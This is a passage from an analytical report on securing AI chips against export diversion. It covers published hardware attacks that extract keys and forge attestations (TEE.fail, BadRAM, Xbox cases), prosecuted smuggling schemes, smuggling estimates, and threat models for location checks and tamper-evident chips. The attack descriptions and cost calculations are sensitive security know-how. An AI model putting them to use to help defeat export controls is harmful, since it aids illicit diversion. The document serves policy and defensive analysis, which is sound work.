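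But TEE.fail extracted the key of the Intel processor beside the Nvidia GPU, not the GPU's own device key. Chuang and colleagues then presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, which was possible because Nvidia's attestations weren't tied to a particular virtual machine. A location check that runs on the server's main processor could be vulnerable to the same attack. A check that requires every GPU to sign with its own registered key should be safer, because a borrowed GPU can't sign with another GPU's key.

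The GPU's own key may also be harder to reach. A server's memory modules plug into sockets on the circuit board, but the H100's memory is in the same package as the processor. TEE.fail is therefore strong evidence about server processors but weaker evidence about the cost of faking an AI chip's location.

### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. AMD also declined to fix a related problem in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

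Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs. He points out that Nvidia had also claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". A regulator who relied on that claim could easily overestimate how much protection the existing hardware provides.

The manufacturers' position makes more sense for cloud computing, because machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes.

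Stronger protection is possible, but it costs more. Intel's early version for personal computers encrypted a few hundred megabytes of memory with a method that resists this class of attack. Servers may need to encrypt a terabyte or more, and manufacturers chose a weaker method that is faster at that scale. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly increase the total cost of owning a server. A device key is very small, so protecting it alone should cost much less than protecting all the memory.

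Chuang and colleagues recommend location verification, so that customers can tell whether a server is in a secure data centre or in an attacker's hands. This creates a difficulty for export control, because a ping-based check needs a device key that is safe wherever the chip is. If the key is safe only in a guarded building, the check can't prove that the chip is in one.

### Did the OC level predict the outcome?

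RAND's experts gave attackers at OC1, OC2 and OC3 at most a 20% chance of breaking into hardware built to keep secrets. The reports of these attacks don't use RAND's scale, so the levels in this table are rough judgements based on staff, time and money.

| Case | Equipment | Level to develop | Level to repeat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox, 2002 | Under $100 for the main parts | OC2 | OC1 | Huang extracted a key shared by every console |
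| IBM 4758, 2000–2005 | No published figure | OC3 | – | Anderson's team never broke the hardware |
| Xbox One, 2026 | Custom tools, no published price | OC2 or OC3 | Probably OC2 | Gaasedelen broke early models after about 12 years |
| BadRAM, 2024 | $10 | OC3 | OC2 | Worked until Intel and AMD issued software fixes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | OC3 | OC2 | Worked on Intel and AMD servers |
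| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | OC3 | OC2 | Extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel servers |

The attackers succeeded in five of the six cases, although RAND would have given each of them a low chance. However, the server attacks are a poor test of RAND's score because it applies to hardware that is supposed to withstand physical attack. The manufacturers never promised that their hardware would, and RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not.

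The IBM 4758 and the Xbox One are better tests of the score, and they fit it reasonably well. Suppose 20 capable groups seriously attacked the Xbox One and only Gaasedelen broke its start-up code. The success rate would be 5%, well within RAND's lowest band. Nobody knows the real number of groups, but a popular device attracts many attackers, and only one has to succeed. The low score could therefore be right for each group and still lead a manufacturer to underestimate the chance that someone will break the device.

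The levels are less useful for telling the devices apart. Teams at about OC3 failed against the IBM 4758 and succeeded against modern servers within a few years. An engineer might have predicted this from what each device was designed to resist, but not from the attackers' level alone.

Published attacks are also a biased sample. They favor cheap attacks, because a university team can afford a $1,000 attack and the low price makes the result more interesting. Researchers who spend a year on a chip and fail may have no paper to show for it. Anderson's failure is public largely because he described it in a textbook. Some successes are also missing from the record, since a state that spent $10 million on breaking a chip would rarely announce it.

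A published price is therefore an upper limit on the equipment cost of the cheapest attack on that device, since somebody has already broken it for that amount. It isn't an estimate for another device, and averaging the prices in the table would be meaningless. The laboratories that certify smartcards also record failed attacks, so their figures are probably less biased, but they don't usually publish them.

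### How long a rating lasts

A regulator who rates a chip when it goes on sale needs the rating to hold for as long as the chip is useful. The cost of the equipment fell from $170,000 to under $1,000 in about five years, since the higher estimate comes from a 2020 paper. That moved the equipment from an OC3 budget to an OC1 budget on RAND's scale, and from specialised to standard on the Common Criteria's scale. The Common Criteria change removes four points, enough to lower a device from the bottom of the moderate band to the bottom of the enhanced-basic band.

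Falling prices explain only part of this. Chuang and colleagues used outdated instruments not designed for the job, and they consider the old estimate far too high in any case. A rating can therefore be wrong on the day of sale because the evaluator assumed attackers would buy the proper equipment. Huang had similarly used an alternative to a $25,000 instrument 23 years earlier.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan server processors using only software, without any physical work. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys it uses to attest to its firmware. Anyone with the secret can probably keep signing statements that the firmware is up to date, even if it isn't. This is a serious problem for any scheme that gives licences only to updated chips, because the update check would rely on the stolen secret.

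Firmware updates can restore some of the lost protection, and Intel and AMD used them to address BadRAM. AMD also released updates in December 2025 for a different attack that needs physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside its threat model. A manufacturer may therefore release updates for attacks it considers out of scope, but a diverter still needs a reason to install them.

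No update can stop TEE.fail, because the attack exploits a weakness in the circuits that encrypt memory. Intel has indicated that it can't change these circuits through microcode, the low-level software inside a processor. Servers already sold will remain vulnerable for as long as they run. Manufacturers can fix the next generation, as Microsoft did when it strengthened later versions of the Xbox One, so a rating should apply to one hardware revision, not a whole product line.

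The rating doesn't have to last forever, because the chip loses value while the attack gets cheaper. Suppose a chip is worth $25,000 when it goes on sale and an attack costs $1 million to develop, so the attacker needs 40 chips to break even. If the attack's cost halves every two years, it falls to about $177,000 after five years. The attacker then needs only about seven chips if they are still worth $25,000 each. But if the chip's value also halves every two years, it has fallen to about $4,400, and the attacker still needs 40.

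These rates are invented, but a regulator would have to make the same comparison. Protection can weaken considerably without attracting more diverters if the chips become obsolete at least as fast. A sudden break in the first year is more damaging than a gradual decline, because the chips are most valuable then and the manufacturer may still be selling the vulnerable design.

The record gives little basis for predicting how long a device's protections will last. The first Xbox's lasted six months and the Xbox One's lasted about 12 years. Nvidia's H100, its first GPU with confidential computing, shipped in 2023, according to the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, and TEE.fail undermined its confidential-computing guarantees about two years later. If AI chips have a useful life of around five years, a design like the Xbox One's could stay secure for longer than that, while one that relied on today's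 server protections would already have failed.

### What AI changes

Much of the work in these attacks consists of reading, writing and testing code, which AI models can do. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how Intel's processors assign data to memory modules and then modify an operating system. Gaasedelen had to infer what a chip was doing from faint signals. AI could help experts do such tasks faster, and it could write the software that runs long series of attempts.

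Some attacks need no physical work, even when the owner is the attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* covers Fabricked, a 2026 software attack that lets the operator of an AMD server forge attestations and works every time. Anderson describes an earlier case in which two researchers found a flaw in a bank security module by testing an emulator, a software imitation that came with the developer's kit. They needed the real device only to confirm the result. AI agents could search for flaws like these around the clock without ruining any chips.

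The case for AI having a large effect on physical attacks is weaker. An AI model can design a circuit board, explain how to use an instrument or interpret its measurements, but it can't supply steady hands, a microscope or spare chips. It may help a competent technician do work that used to need an expert, though how much it helps probably varies a lot between soldering a circuit board and editing the wiring inside a chip.

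The distinction affects how many chips a diverter needs to break even. Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop, of which $700,000 pays for software and analysis. If AI cuts that part by 90%, the total falls to $370,000. At $25,000 a chip, and ignoring the cost of repeating the attack, the diverter would need 15 chips to break even instead of 40. If the whole $1 million went to software and analysis, the same cut would reduce the total to $100,000, and the diverter would need four chips.

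The calculation leaves out the cost of attacking each chip, which AI may hardly change if the work is physical. Designs that force attackers to do expensive physical work on each chip are therefore likely to hold up better against AI than designs that rely on good reverse engineers being scarce.

AI also makes RAND's staffing figures harder to use. One engineer with AI agents might do much of an OC3 syndicate's software work on an OC2 budget. Manufacturers can use the same tools to find flaws before they ship a chip, and this may well favour them for firmware, which they can test at length and update later. But they have to find flaws in the silicon itself before production, while an attacker can keep looking for as long as the chip is in use.

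## Where do known chip diverters fall on the scale?

In the best-documented cases of chip diversion, the accused allegedly used front companies, false paperwork and, in the largest prosecution, thousands of fake servers. Nobody appears to have attacked a chip itself. Turnover in these cases ranges from about $4 million to $2.5 billion, so they are a reasonable test of whether wealth and technical skill rise together, as they do on RAND's single cumulative scale.

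### From 400 chips to billions of dollars

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes a small scheme. Prosecutors charged four people. Two owned Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that allegedly did no real-estate business and served as a front for buying Nvidia GPUs. Another allegedly supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 A100s, an older model, to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The group allegedly received $3.89 million from China over about two years. The allegations were unproven as of November 2025.

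Much of the known trade is on this scale or smaller. The Department of Justice alleges in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* that three people tried to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a California company and ship them through Thailand. Kondi, of the research group C4ADS, found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight GPUs.

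Two cases of about $300 million differ mainly in how the law treats the seller. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2024) quotes a Bloomberg investigation of Shreya, a drugmaker in Mumbai. According to trade data, Shreya exported 1,111 advanced Dell servers to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024. Bloomberg found specifications for 998 of them, all with H100s, which comes to almost 8,000 chips at eight per server. The Decoder reports that India considers the exports legal and that Shreya borrowed $86 million from a Moscow bank between 2011 and 2013. The shipments appear in commercial trade records, so Shreya doesn't seem to have hidden much.

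The other seller, Greg Lui, is a computer dealer in California, where US law does reach him. Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork to send servers to China through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The alleged route ran through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). Lui's company allegedly received $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government.

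The largest prosecution involves people connected to Supermicro, a California server maker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan office manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three directed a company in Southeast Asia, which they call Company-1, to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as their user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought. The only amount that prosecutors specify as going to China is about $510 million, in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

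Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had room for all its servers. The group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

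Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea supports the outline of the account but doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

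The largest case by dollar value is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, though it may not have diverted any of it. Kondi examined the company's ownership and found owners who may have ties to China. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by the research group Epoch AI in *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 might be in China, in storage, or somewhere else, so Epoch's estimate of diverted chips ranges from zero to 50,000.

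On 16 November, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but announced no charges. A week later, Commerce added the company to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred. Megaspeed's former chief executive has been accused of ties to Beijing, but Singapore investigated her and found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls and, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its GPUs.

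### Trying to assign a level

The table lists separate grades for four of the cases on several of RAND's criteria. The budget grades are based on the assumption that a diverter could spend 5% of his turnover on defeating a check. All the grades are rough judgements, and the allegations are treated as true only for this exercise.

| Case | People | Duration | Budget at 5% of turnover | Technical skill shown | Best single level |
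|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Four charged: between OC2 and OC3 | About two years: OC5 | $195,000: OC3 | None | OC1 or OC2 |
| Shreya | Unknown | Five months: OC3 | $15 million: OC5 | None | OC1 or OC2 |
| Lui's company | One charged, others involved | One to two years: OC4 | $15 million: OC5 | None | OC1 or OC2 |
| Supermicro case | Three charged, plus brokers and executives: OC3 | About two years: OC5 | $125 million: OC5 | Replicas and labels | OC3, as insiders |

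Megaspeed gets no level, because nobody has shown that it diverted chips.

Each group's single level depends mostly on what the group has shown it can do. The Supermicro defendants get a higher level because RAND's OC3 includes insiders with little expertise but significant access. A co-founder who can allegedly get a compliance hold lifted fits that description well. But his access is to orders and audits, and an executive at a server maker doesn't necessarily have access to the keys Nvidia uses to sign its firmware.

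Turnover in the Supermicro case was more than 600 times that of the Janford group, but neither group showed any ability to attack hardware or software. The larger operation was better organised, allegedly with an insider at the supplier, a customer with a plausible business, a logistics firm, rented warehouses and enough replicas to fill them. RAND includes skills of this sort, such as human intelligence and physical operations, but an OC4 team is also good at hacking, and these diverters don't seem to have been.

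The four cases show that a regulator who inferred from a $2.5 billion order book that a diverter had a team of chip engineers would probably have been wrong. They are too few to prove that wealth and technical skill are unrelated among diverters in general.

State involvement doesn't fit the scale much better. None of these accounts describes a government running the operation. In Lui's case the Chinese government is allegedly the customer, and in Shreya's the Indian government regards the trade as lawful. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China either. A Shenzhen dealer with no technical skill therefore has the same legal cover as an OC4 operation for the domestic part of his business.

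### How much of the turnover could pay for an attack?

Most of a diverter's revenue goes to his supplier. Lui's company may have received $176 million in ten months, but it had to pay for servers. In one alleged transaction, it ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million. The difference between what a diverter pays for servers and what he sells them for is a better measure of what he can spend.

Epoch AI lists the resale price and the manufacturer's price for two brokers whom journalists interviewed or investigated. One sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million when the manufacturer's price was around $50 million, a markup of about $26,500 a chip. The other sold 4,800 chips for $230 million when the manufacturer's price was $180 million, a markup of about $10,400 a chip. Some of the markup pays for transport, commissions and other middlemen, but CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become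 a National Security Priority* (2025) still puts the likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million in total, compared with the $55 million a year BIS had to enforce all its export controls.

The two brokers' markups were 51% and 22% of their sales, so the 5% in the table is probably too low for some diverters. At 22%, the Janford group would have had about $860,000, which is still within OC3, and a seller with $300 million in sales would have had $66 million.

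The markup also changes the break-even calculation, because a broker deciding whether to stay in the business stands to lose only his markup, not the full price of the chip. If the markup is $10,400 a chip, a $10 million attack breaks even at about 960 chips, compared with 400 if each chip is valued at $25,000. Shreya's 8,000 chips would easily have been enough, but the Janford group's 400 would have fallen short, especially since A100s sell for much less than newer models.

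### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The total across diverters matters because a laboratory could sell one attack to many of them, and that total has grown quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Allen said in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that industry sources had told him large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. By mid-2024, The Information had interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

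CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It ran many simulations of two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large lots directly from server or chip makers and passing on a share of them. CNAS based its inputs on reported cases where it could, but had to guess how many such fronts exist.

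Epoch AI approached the number from both ends of the trade:

- **Chips leaving lawful supply chains.** Epoch listed 12 alleged cases involving about 157,000 chips. It reduced the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it for cases that nobody has discovered. Its median assumption is that about 25% of diverted chips have come to light.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume per seller, then added an allowance for chips that bypass the open market.

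The combined estimate through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit measures computing power, so one newer chip can count as two or more. The number of physical chips, which matters more for the cost of an attack, is about 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to 1.1 million.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Epoch's main text allows for a detection rate from 10% to 80%, though a note gives the upper end as 60%. If the listed cases were all accurate, a 10% rate would imply about 1.6 million smuggled chips in total, and an 80% rate about 200,000.

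For 2024 alone, Epoch's median of 169,000 chips is close to CNAS's 140,000. Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS, and both rely on much of the same journalism, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, though rarely by a factor of six. At the price of Shreya's shipments, about $34,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion gap on this one route would pay for roughly 95,000 chips.

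Two cases, Supermicro and the disputed Megaspeed chips, make up more than 80% of the chips on Epoch's list. Small cases may be harder to find, so the real trade could be less concentrated. But at least one diverter may have been large enough to fund serious research on its own. Epoch estimates that Company-1 bought about 80,000 chips. A $10 million attack that worked on all of them would cost $125 a chip, and even a $1 billion attack would cost $12,500 a chip, less than half the average purchase price of about $31,000.

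The cost per chip would be higher in practice, because Company-1 bought several chip models. If half the chips were B200s, as Epoch assumes, and the attack worked only on those, the $1 billion attack would cost $25,000 per B200, which few brokers would accept.

### Little skill shown, little skill needed

The main objection to grading diverters by their record is that they have not needed much skill. If a false invoice gets a server through, a diverter has no reason to hire a chip engineer, so the record does not show whether diverters could defeat stronger controls.

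Some evidence suggests that diverters respond when checks get harder. Those in the Supermicro case allegedly used the replicas in response to audits. Allen quotes a report that other smugglers, warned of an inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and that some resellers regularly looked for them. In each case the diverters did about as much as the check required.

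These responses are limited evidence of what would happen with stronger checks. Looking for a tracker takes patience and relabelling a server takes an afternoon, but neither suggests that the same people could extract a device key. A replica could fool an inspector who reads labels, but it has no key, so it could not answer a signed ping. These diverters would therefore need a different sort of skill to defeat ping-based checks, and nothing in their record shows whether they could acquire it.

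Diverters could try to buy technical expertise. The average profit in CNAS's three cases, about $47 million, is more than four times the OC4 budget ceiling, and pay-TV pirates were hiring commercial laboratories in the 1990s. But a broker who knows shipping may struggle to tell a good chip engineer from a fraud, and every specialist he hires is another possible witness. The research could also take months, while his chips lose value or his buyers go elsewhere.

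A market in ready-made tools would remove most of these difficulties, and small diverters would gain the most. If a laboratory had offered the Janford group a working method for $300,000, it would have cost $750 for each of the group's 400 chips. The group might have found the offer attractive, since it received at most $9,725 a chip, the amount if all the money from China was for those 400.

Court records are also a biased sample, because they cover only people who got caught. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice count 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, and Epoch's detection rate implies that most diverted chips were handled by other people. Some of them may be far more capable, but the bias is probably modest for technical skill. As long as paperwork is enough to divert chips, being able to open a chip doesn't help anyone avoid arrest, so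 there is no particular reason to expect skilled diverters to be caught less often. That would change once location checks became common.

The more serious gap in the record concerns the buyers. Nearly everyone in these cases resold the chips, and the accusations stop roughly at the Chinese border. A broker needs to deceive the supplier for a few weeks, but the customer needs the chips to run for years. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Epoch AI lists a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. A broker at OC1 or OC2 can sell to either kind of customer, and a customer with defence ties may be able to get help from a state laboratory.

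Such a customer has little reason to do so as long as chips that ignore location checks keep computing. If those chips slowed down or stopped, the customer would want chips that someone had already unlocked, and brokers who couldn't supply them would lose the customer's business.

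## What attacker levels would suit AI chips?

Researchers have proposed at least five threat models for AI chips with built-in controls. Unlike RAND's levels, all five allow for an attacker who owns the chip. However, none gives a full set of figures for people, money and time, and only one deals specifically with diversion. Together, they still cover much of what a scale for diverters would need.

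### Threat models for governed chips

IAPS uses three adversary classes from CNAS for location checks, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same three. The other models divide attackers differently.

| Threat model | What separates attackers | Protection that follows | What it doesn't measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, IAPS, O'Gara and colleagues | Willingness to spend and fear of discovery | From basic security up to provably secure systems | Budgets in dollars, skill, number of chips |
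| *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Type of organisation: commercial, well-resourced non-state, or state | Signed firmware, then defences against physical attack, then evidence of tampering | Budgets, staff, number of chips |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | A covert $1 billion private project, or a state attacking openly | Thousands of security blocks in each chip | Staff, time, and anyone with less money |
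| Baker and colleagues | No levels: any firm or state that uses thousands of chips for months | Up to six independent layers of checks | How attackers differ in money and skill |
| Avellar | Role in the trade: state-linked buyer, company using intermediaries, or broker | A choice of ten checks, used in combination | Budgets and technical skill |

Grading attackers by their fear of discovery is useful, but that measure alone groups very different attackers together. IAPS gives both international shell companies and Huawei as examples of covert adversaries. Huawei designs its own AI chips, while a shell company may have no staff. A check that defeats the shell company may not delay Huawei for long, yet IAPS recommends the same "exceptionally secure" protection against both.

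CNAS would raise protection in stages. Firmware updates could soon add an early form of operating licence to chips going to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, and later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, which reduces the need for inspections. The Commerce Department could approve exports to riskier destinations as chips became more secure. This links protection to a chip's destination, which an exporter usually knows better than who will attack it.

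Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more useful to an engineer because it describes what each tier would probably try. A commercial actor looks for weak firmware or rearranges its work so that monitoring software doesn't recognise it as AI training. A well-resourced group in a permissive country might measure a chip's power use to learn its secrets, or disturb the voltage to corrupt a licence check. A state can edit circuits or reverse-engineer the whole design in the kind of laboratory chipmakers use to investigate faulty chips.

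The boundary between the two lower tiers looks doubtful. The TEE.fail team physically attacked servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, so a company that wants to avoid licence fees could afford to do the same. It would need the right people, but Ansari doesn't specify how many people or how much money the attackers in each tier have.

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives its main attacker a budget of about $1 billion. This attacker is a secret private project with considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Its budget matches the ceiling of RAND's OC5, but it has no state behind it. Spread over 10,000 chips, the budget comes to $100,000 a chip, four times the $25,000 that a chip might cost. Nobody would pay this to resell the chips. It makes sense only for someone who wants to build dangerous AI and can't get the computing power any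 other way, so the paper's main attacker is a user of chips rather than a smuggler.

The harder case in Petrie's paper is a state that attacks openly, may have helped make the chip and may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography. The paper therefore recommends several kinds of security block, including some that use no cryptography. The main kind stores no secret, because it only checks the signature on a licence. A location check does need a stored secret, because the chip must use a secret device key to prove which chip it is.

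Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari thinks the transistor limit looks tight once designers add defences against power measurement and glitching. Ansari considers one well-protected enclosure less exposed, because the designer can concentrate the defences there. But an attacker would then have only one target to defeat, whereas with 10,000 blocks they would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

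Baker and colleagues describe a "Prover", a company or government trying to convince a "Verifier" that it is following the rules, but they don't grade attackers. The Verifier can combine chip security with network monitoring, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, so that verification doesn't fail if one layer does. Their history of hardware security also gives reason not to grade attackers by money. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel component for storing cryptographic keys. The paper's threshold of thousands of chips leaves out a reseller with 400.

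Avellar's is the only one of these threat models written for diversion. It fits the known cases well because it separates the people who want the chips from the people who supply them. It gives each check one rating for how reliably it would catch any of them, with on-site inspection rated high and document checks low. These ratings are the authors' judgement, and a single rating hides some large differences between these people. An inspector might catch a broker in Malaysia, but would never get into the Chinese laboratory that ends up with the chips.

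### Do physical attacks scale?

Ansari argues that physical attacks by states "do not scale" because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. If so, a state could cheat on only a small number of chips, and others would only need to be able to detect the cheating. Whether the argument holds depends on how much work the chip's design forces the attacker to repeat for each chip.

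The table shows this for 8,000 chips, worth $200 million at $25,000 each. The first two rows use the per-chip costs of the two hypothetical attacks scored earlier with the Common Criteria. The third assumes an edit takes an hour on equipment that costs $100 an hour. The figures exclude development costs.

| Chip design | Work on each chip | Cost for 8,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A shared weakness lets a technician load altered firmware | Half a day | $1.6 million |
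| An expert can extract each chip's own device key | Four days | About $58 million |
| The attacker must disable most of 10,000 security blocks | More than 5,000 edits | At least $4 billion |

Ansari's claim clearly holds for the third design, where the attack costs 20 times as much as the chips. Petrie notes that the circuits of the newest chips are too small for most common editing tools, so the real cost may be higher. A state would do better to buy more chips or make its own.

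The main obstacle to attacking the second design is the 128 years of expert labour it requires. A state with 100 suitable experts could finish in about 15 months, which is slow and expensive but not implausible. The shared weakness presents no such obstacle because ordinary technicians can exploit it.

Some evidence also suggests that people will do physical work on AI hardware in bulk when each item takes little time. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI data centres. This work was on the cards rather than inside the chips, so it is weak evidence about circuit editing, but it shows that a workforce for the easier kinds of tampering already exists.

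A state may not need an attack that scales to thousands of chips. If a weapons laboratory wants 500 chips, extracting their keys at four days each would take eight expert-years and cost $3.6 million. Petrie and Baker et al. deliberately set their thresholds in the thousands because their main concern is large AI projects. An export rule that also aims to keep small numbers of chips from military users can't rely on the attacker running out of experts.

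### When evidence of tampering is enough

Ansari proposes different goals for different attackers. For companies and non-state groups, cheating should cost more than obeying the rules. For states, cheating should leave evidence that someone can find later by carrying out inspections, cutting open sample chips, or spotting inconsistencies in a registry. The goal for states is based on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but can't physically stop a government from misusing them.

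This standard suits a treaty because the chips are in declared data centres, and the government has agreed to admit inspectors and has something to lose if they find a violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identifiers, often at short notice, and check them for tampering. Cameras could monitor the chips in data centres, in storage and in transit.

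Sampling works well against large-scale tampering. If a state has altered 5% of its chips, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it has altered 1%, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors must be able to recognise an altered chip, but if they can, they don't have to examine the whole data centre, and the tampering they are most likely to miss involves only a few chips.

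Diversion removes most of these conditions, because a smuggler never agreed to inspections and loses little if the US government learns that he opened a chip. The IAEA had a similar problem in Iraq, where Avellar notes that its early heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities contributed to its failure to detect the country's secret weapons programme. A cluster of diverted chips is much more like that secret programme than an inspected facility.

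Tamper evidence also adds little when the chips are missing. An inspector in Kuala Lumpur who finds an empty rack already knows that something is wrong. A seal is more useful if the diverter can return a chip in time for the inspection, because it may show that somebody opened the chip while it was away.

Random return requests could create that situation without sending inspectors abroad. Under Avellar's proposal, BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The burden on honest owners should be small, since one large computing centre already replaces about 0.45% of its AI chips a year because of faults. A diverter would have to retrieve the right chip from China within that time. If he had opened it to extract the key, he would have to hand over the evidence or miss the deadline.

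Some attacks leave no trace on the chip for an inspector to find. A software class break doesn't mark the hardware, and an attacker can remove a device clipped between a server and its memory once it has captured a key. A seal on the server's lid might reveal this second attack, but honest technicians also open servers to replace parts, so broken seals would be common even without attacks.

A supply-chain compromise defeats seals completely, because the malicious circuit is already inside when the manufacturer applies them. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, since one change can affect a whole production run. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. Any chip in the sample could reveal a circuit added to the whole run, but if the attacker altered only one customer's batch,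 the sample has to include chips from that batch. O'Gara and colleagues add that smaller features and more layers of wiring make hidden circuits harder to spot.

The alternative is a tamper-proof chip, which doesn't need an inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-proof chips as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with built-in enforcement, because breaking the enclosure destroys the chip's capabilities. It estimates that they are one to five years away. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure whose manufacturing variations generate the secret key, so an attacker who damages it can no longer recover the key, even after switching off the power.

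False alarms would destroy some honest owners' chips. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly destroyed its chip each year, the owner of 8,000 chips would lose eight, on top of about 36 that he would replace anyway at the fault rate above. That might be acceptable, but a false alarm rate ten times higher would destroy 80 chips a year, at a cost of $2 million.

### A candidate profile

None of the published models records both what a diverter can do to one chip and how many chips he wants to do it to. The profile below is a synthesis of the frameworks and cases described so far. It isn't an established scale, and nobody has tested it. It has seven entries instead of one grade:

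| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Development capacity | Available specialists, and the money to develop or buy an attack |
| Per-chip cost | The most the diverter would pay to unlock one more chip |
| Number of chips | How many chips of the same design he has or expects to get |
| Years of possession | How long the chips must keep working or the deception must last |
| Logistics and cover | Front companies, insiders, warehouses and plausible customers |
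| State protection | Which parts of the operation the police will leave alone |
| Need for secrecy | What he loses if someone discovers him, and when it stops mattering |

The first three entries supply the diverter's side of the break-even formula, F/N + c < V. The cost of attacking each chip, c, depends mainly on the chip's design, so the profile records the highest cost per chip the diverter would accept. An engineer can then compare that limit with the actual cost of attacking the chip.

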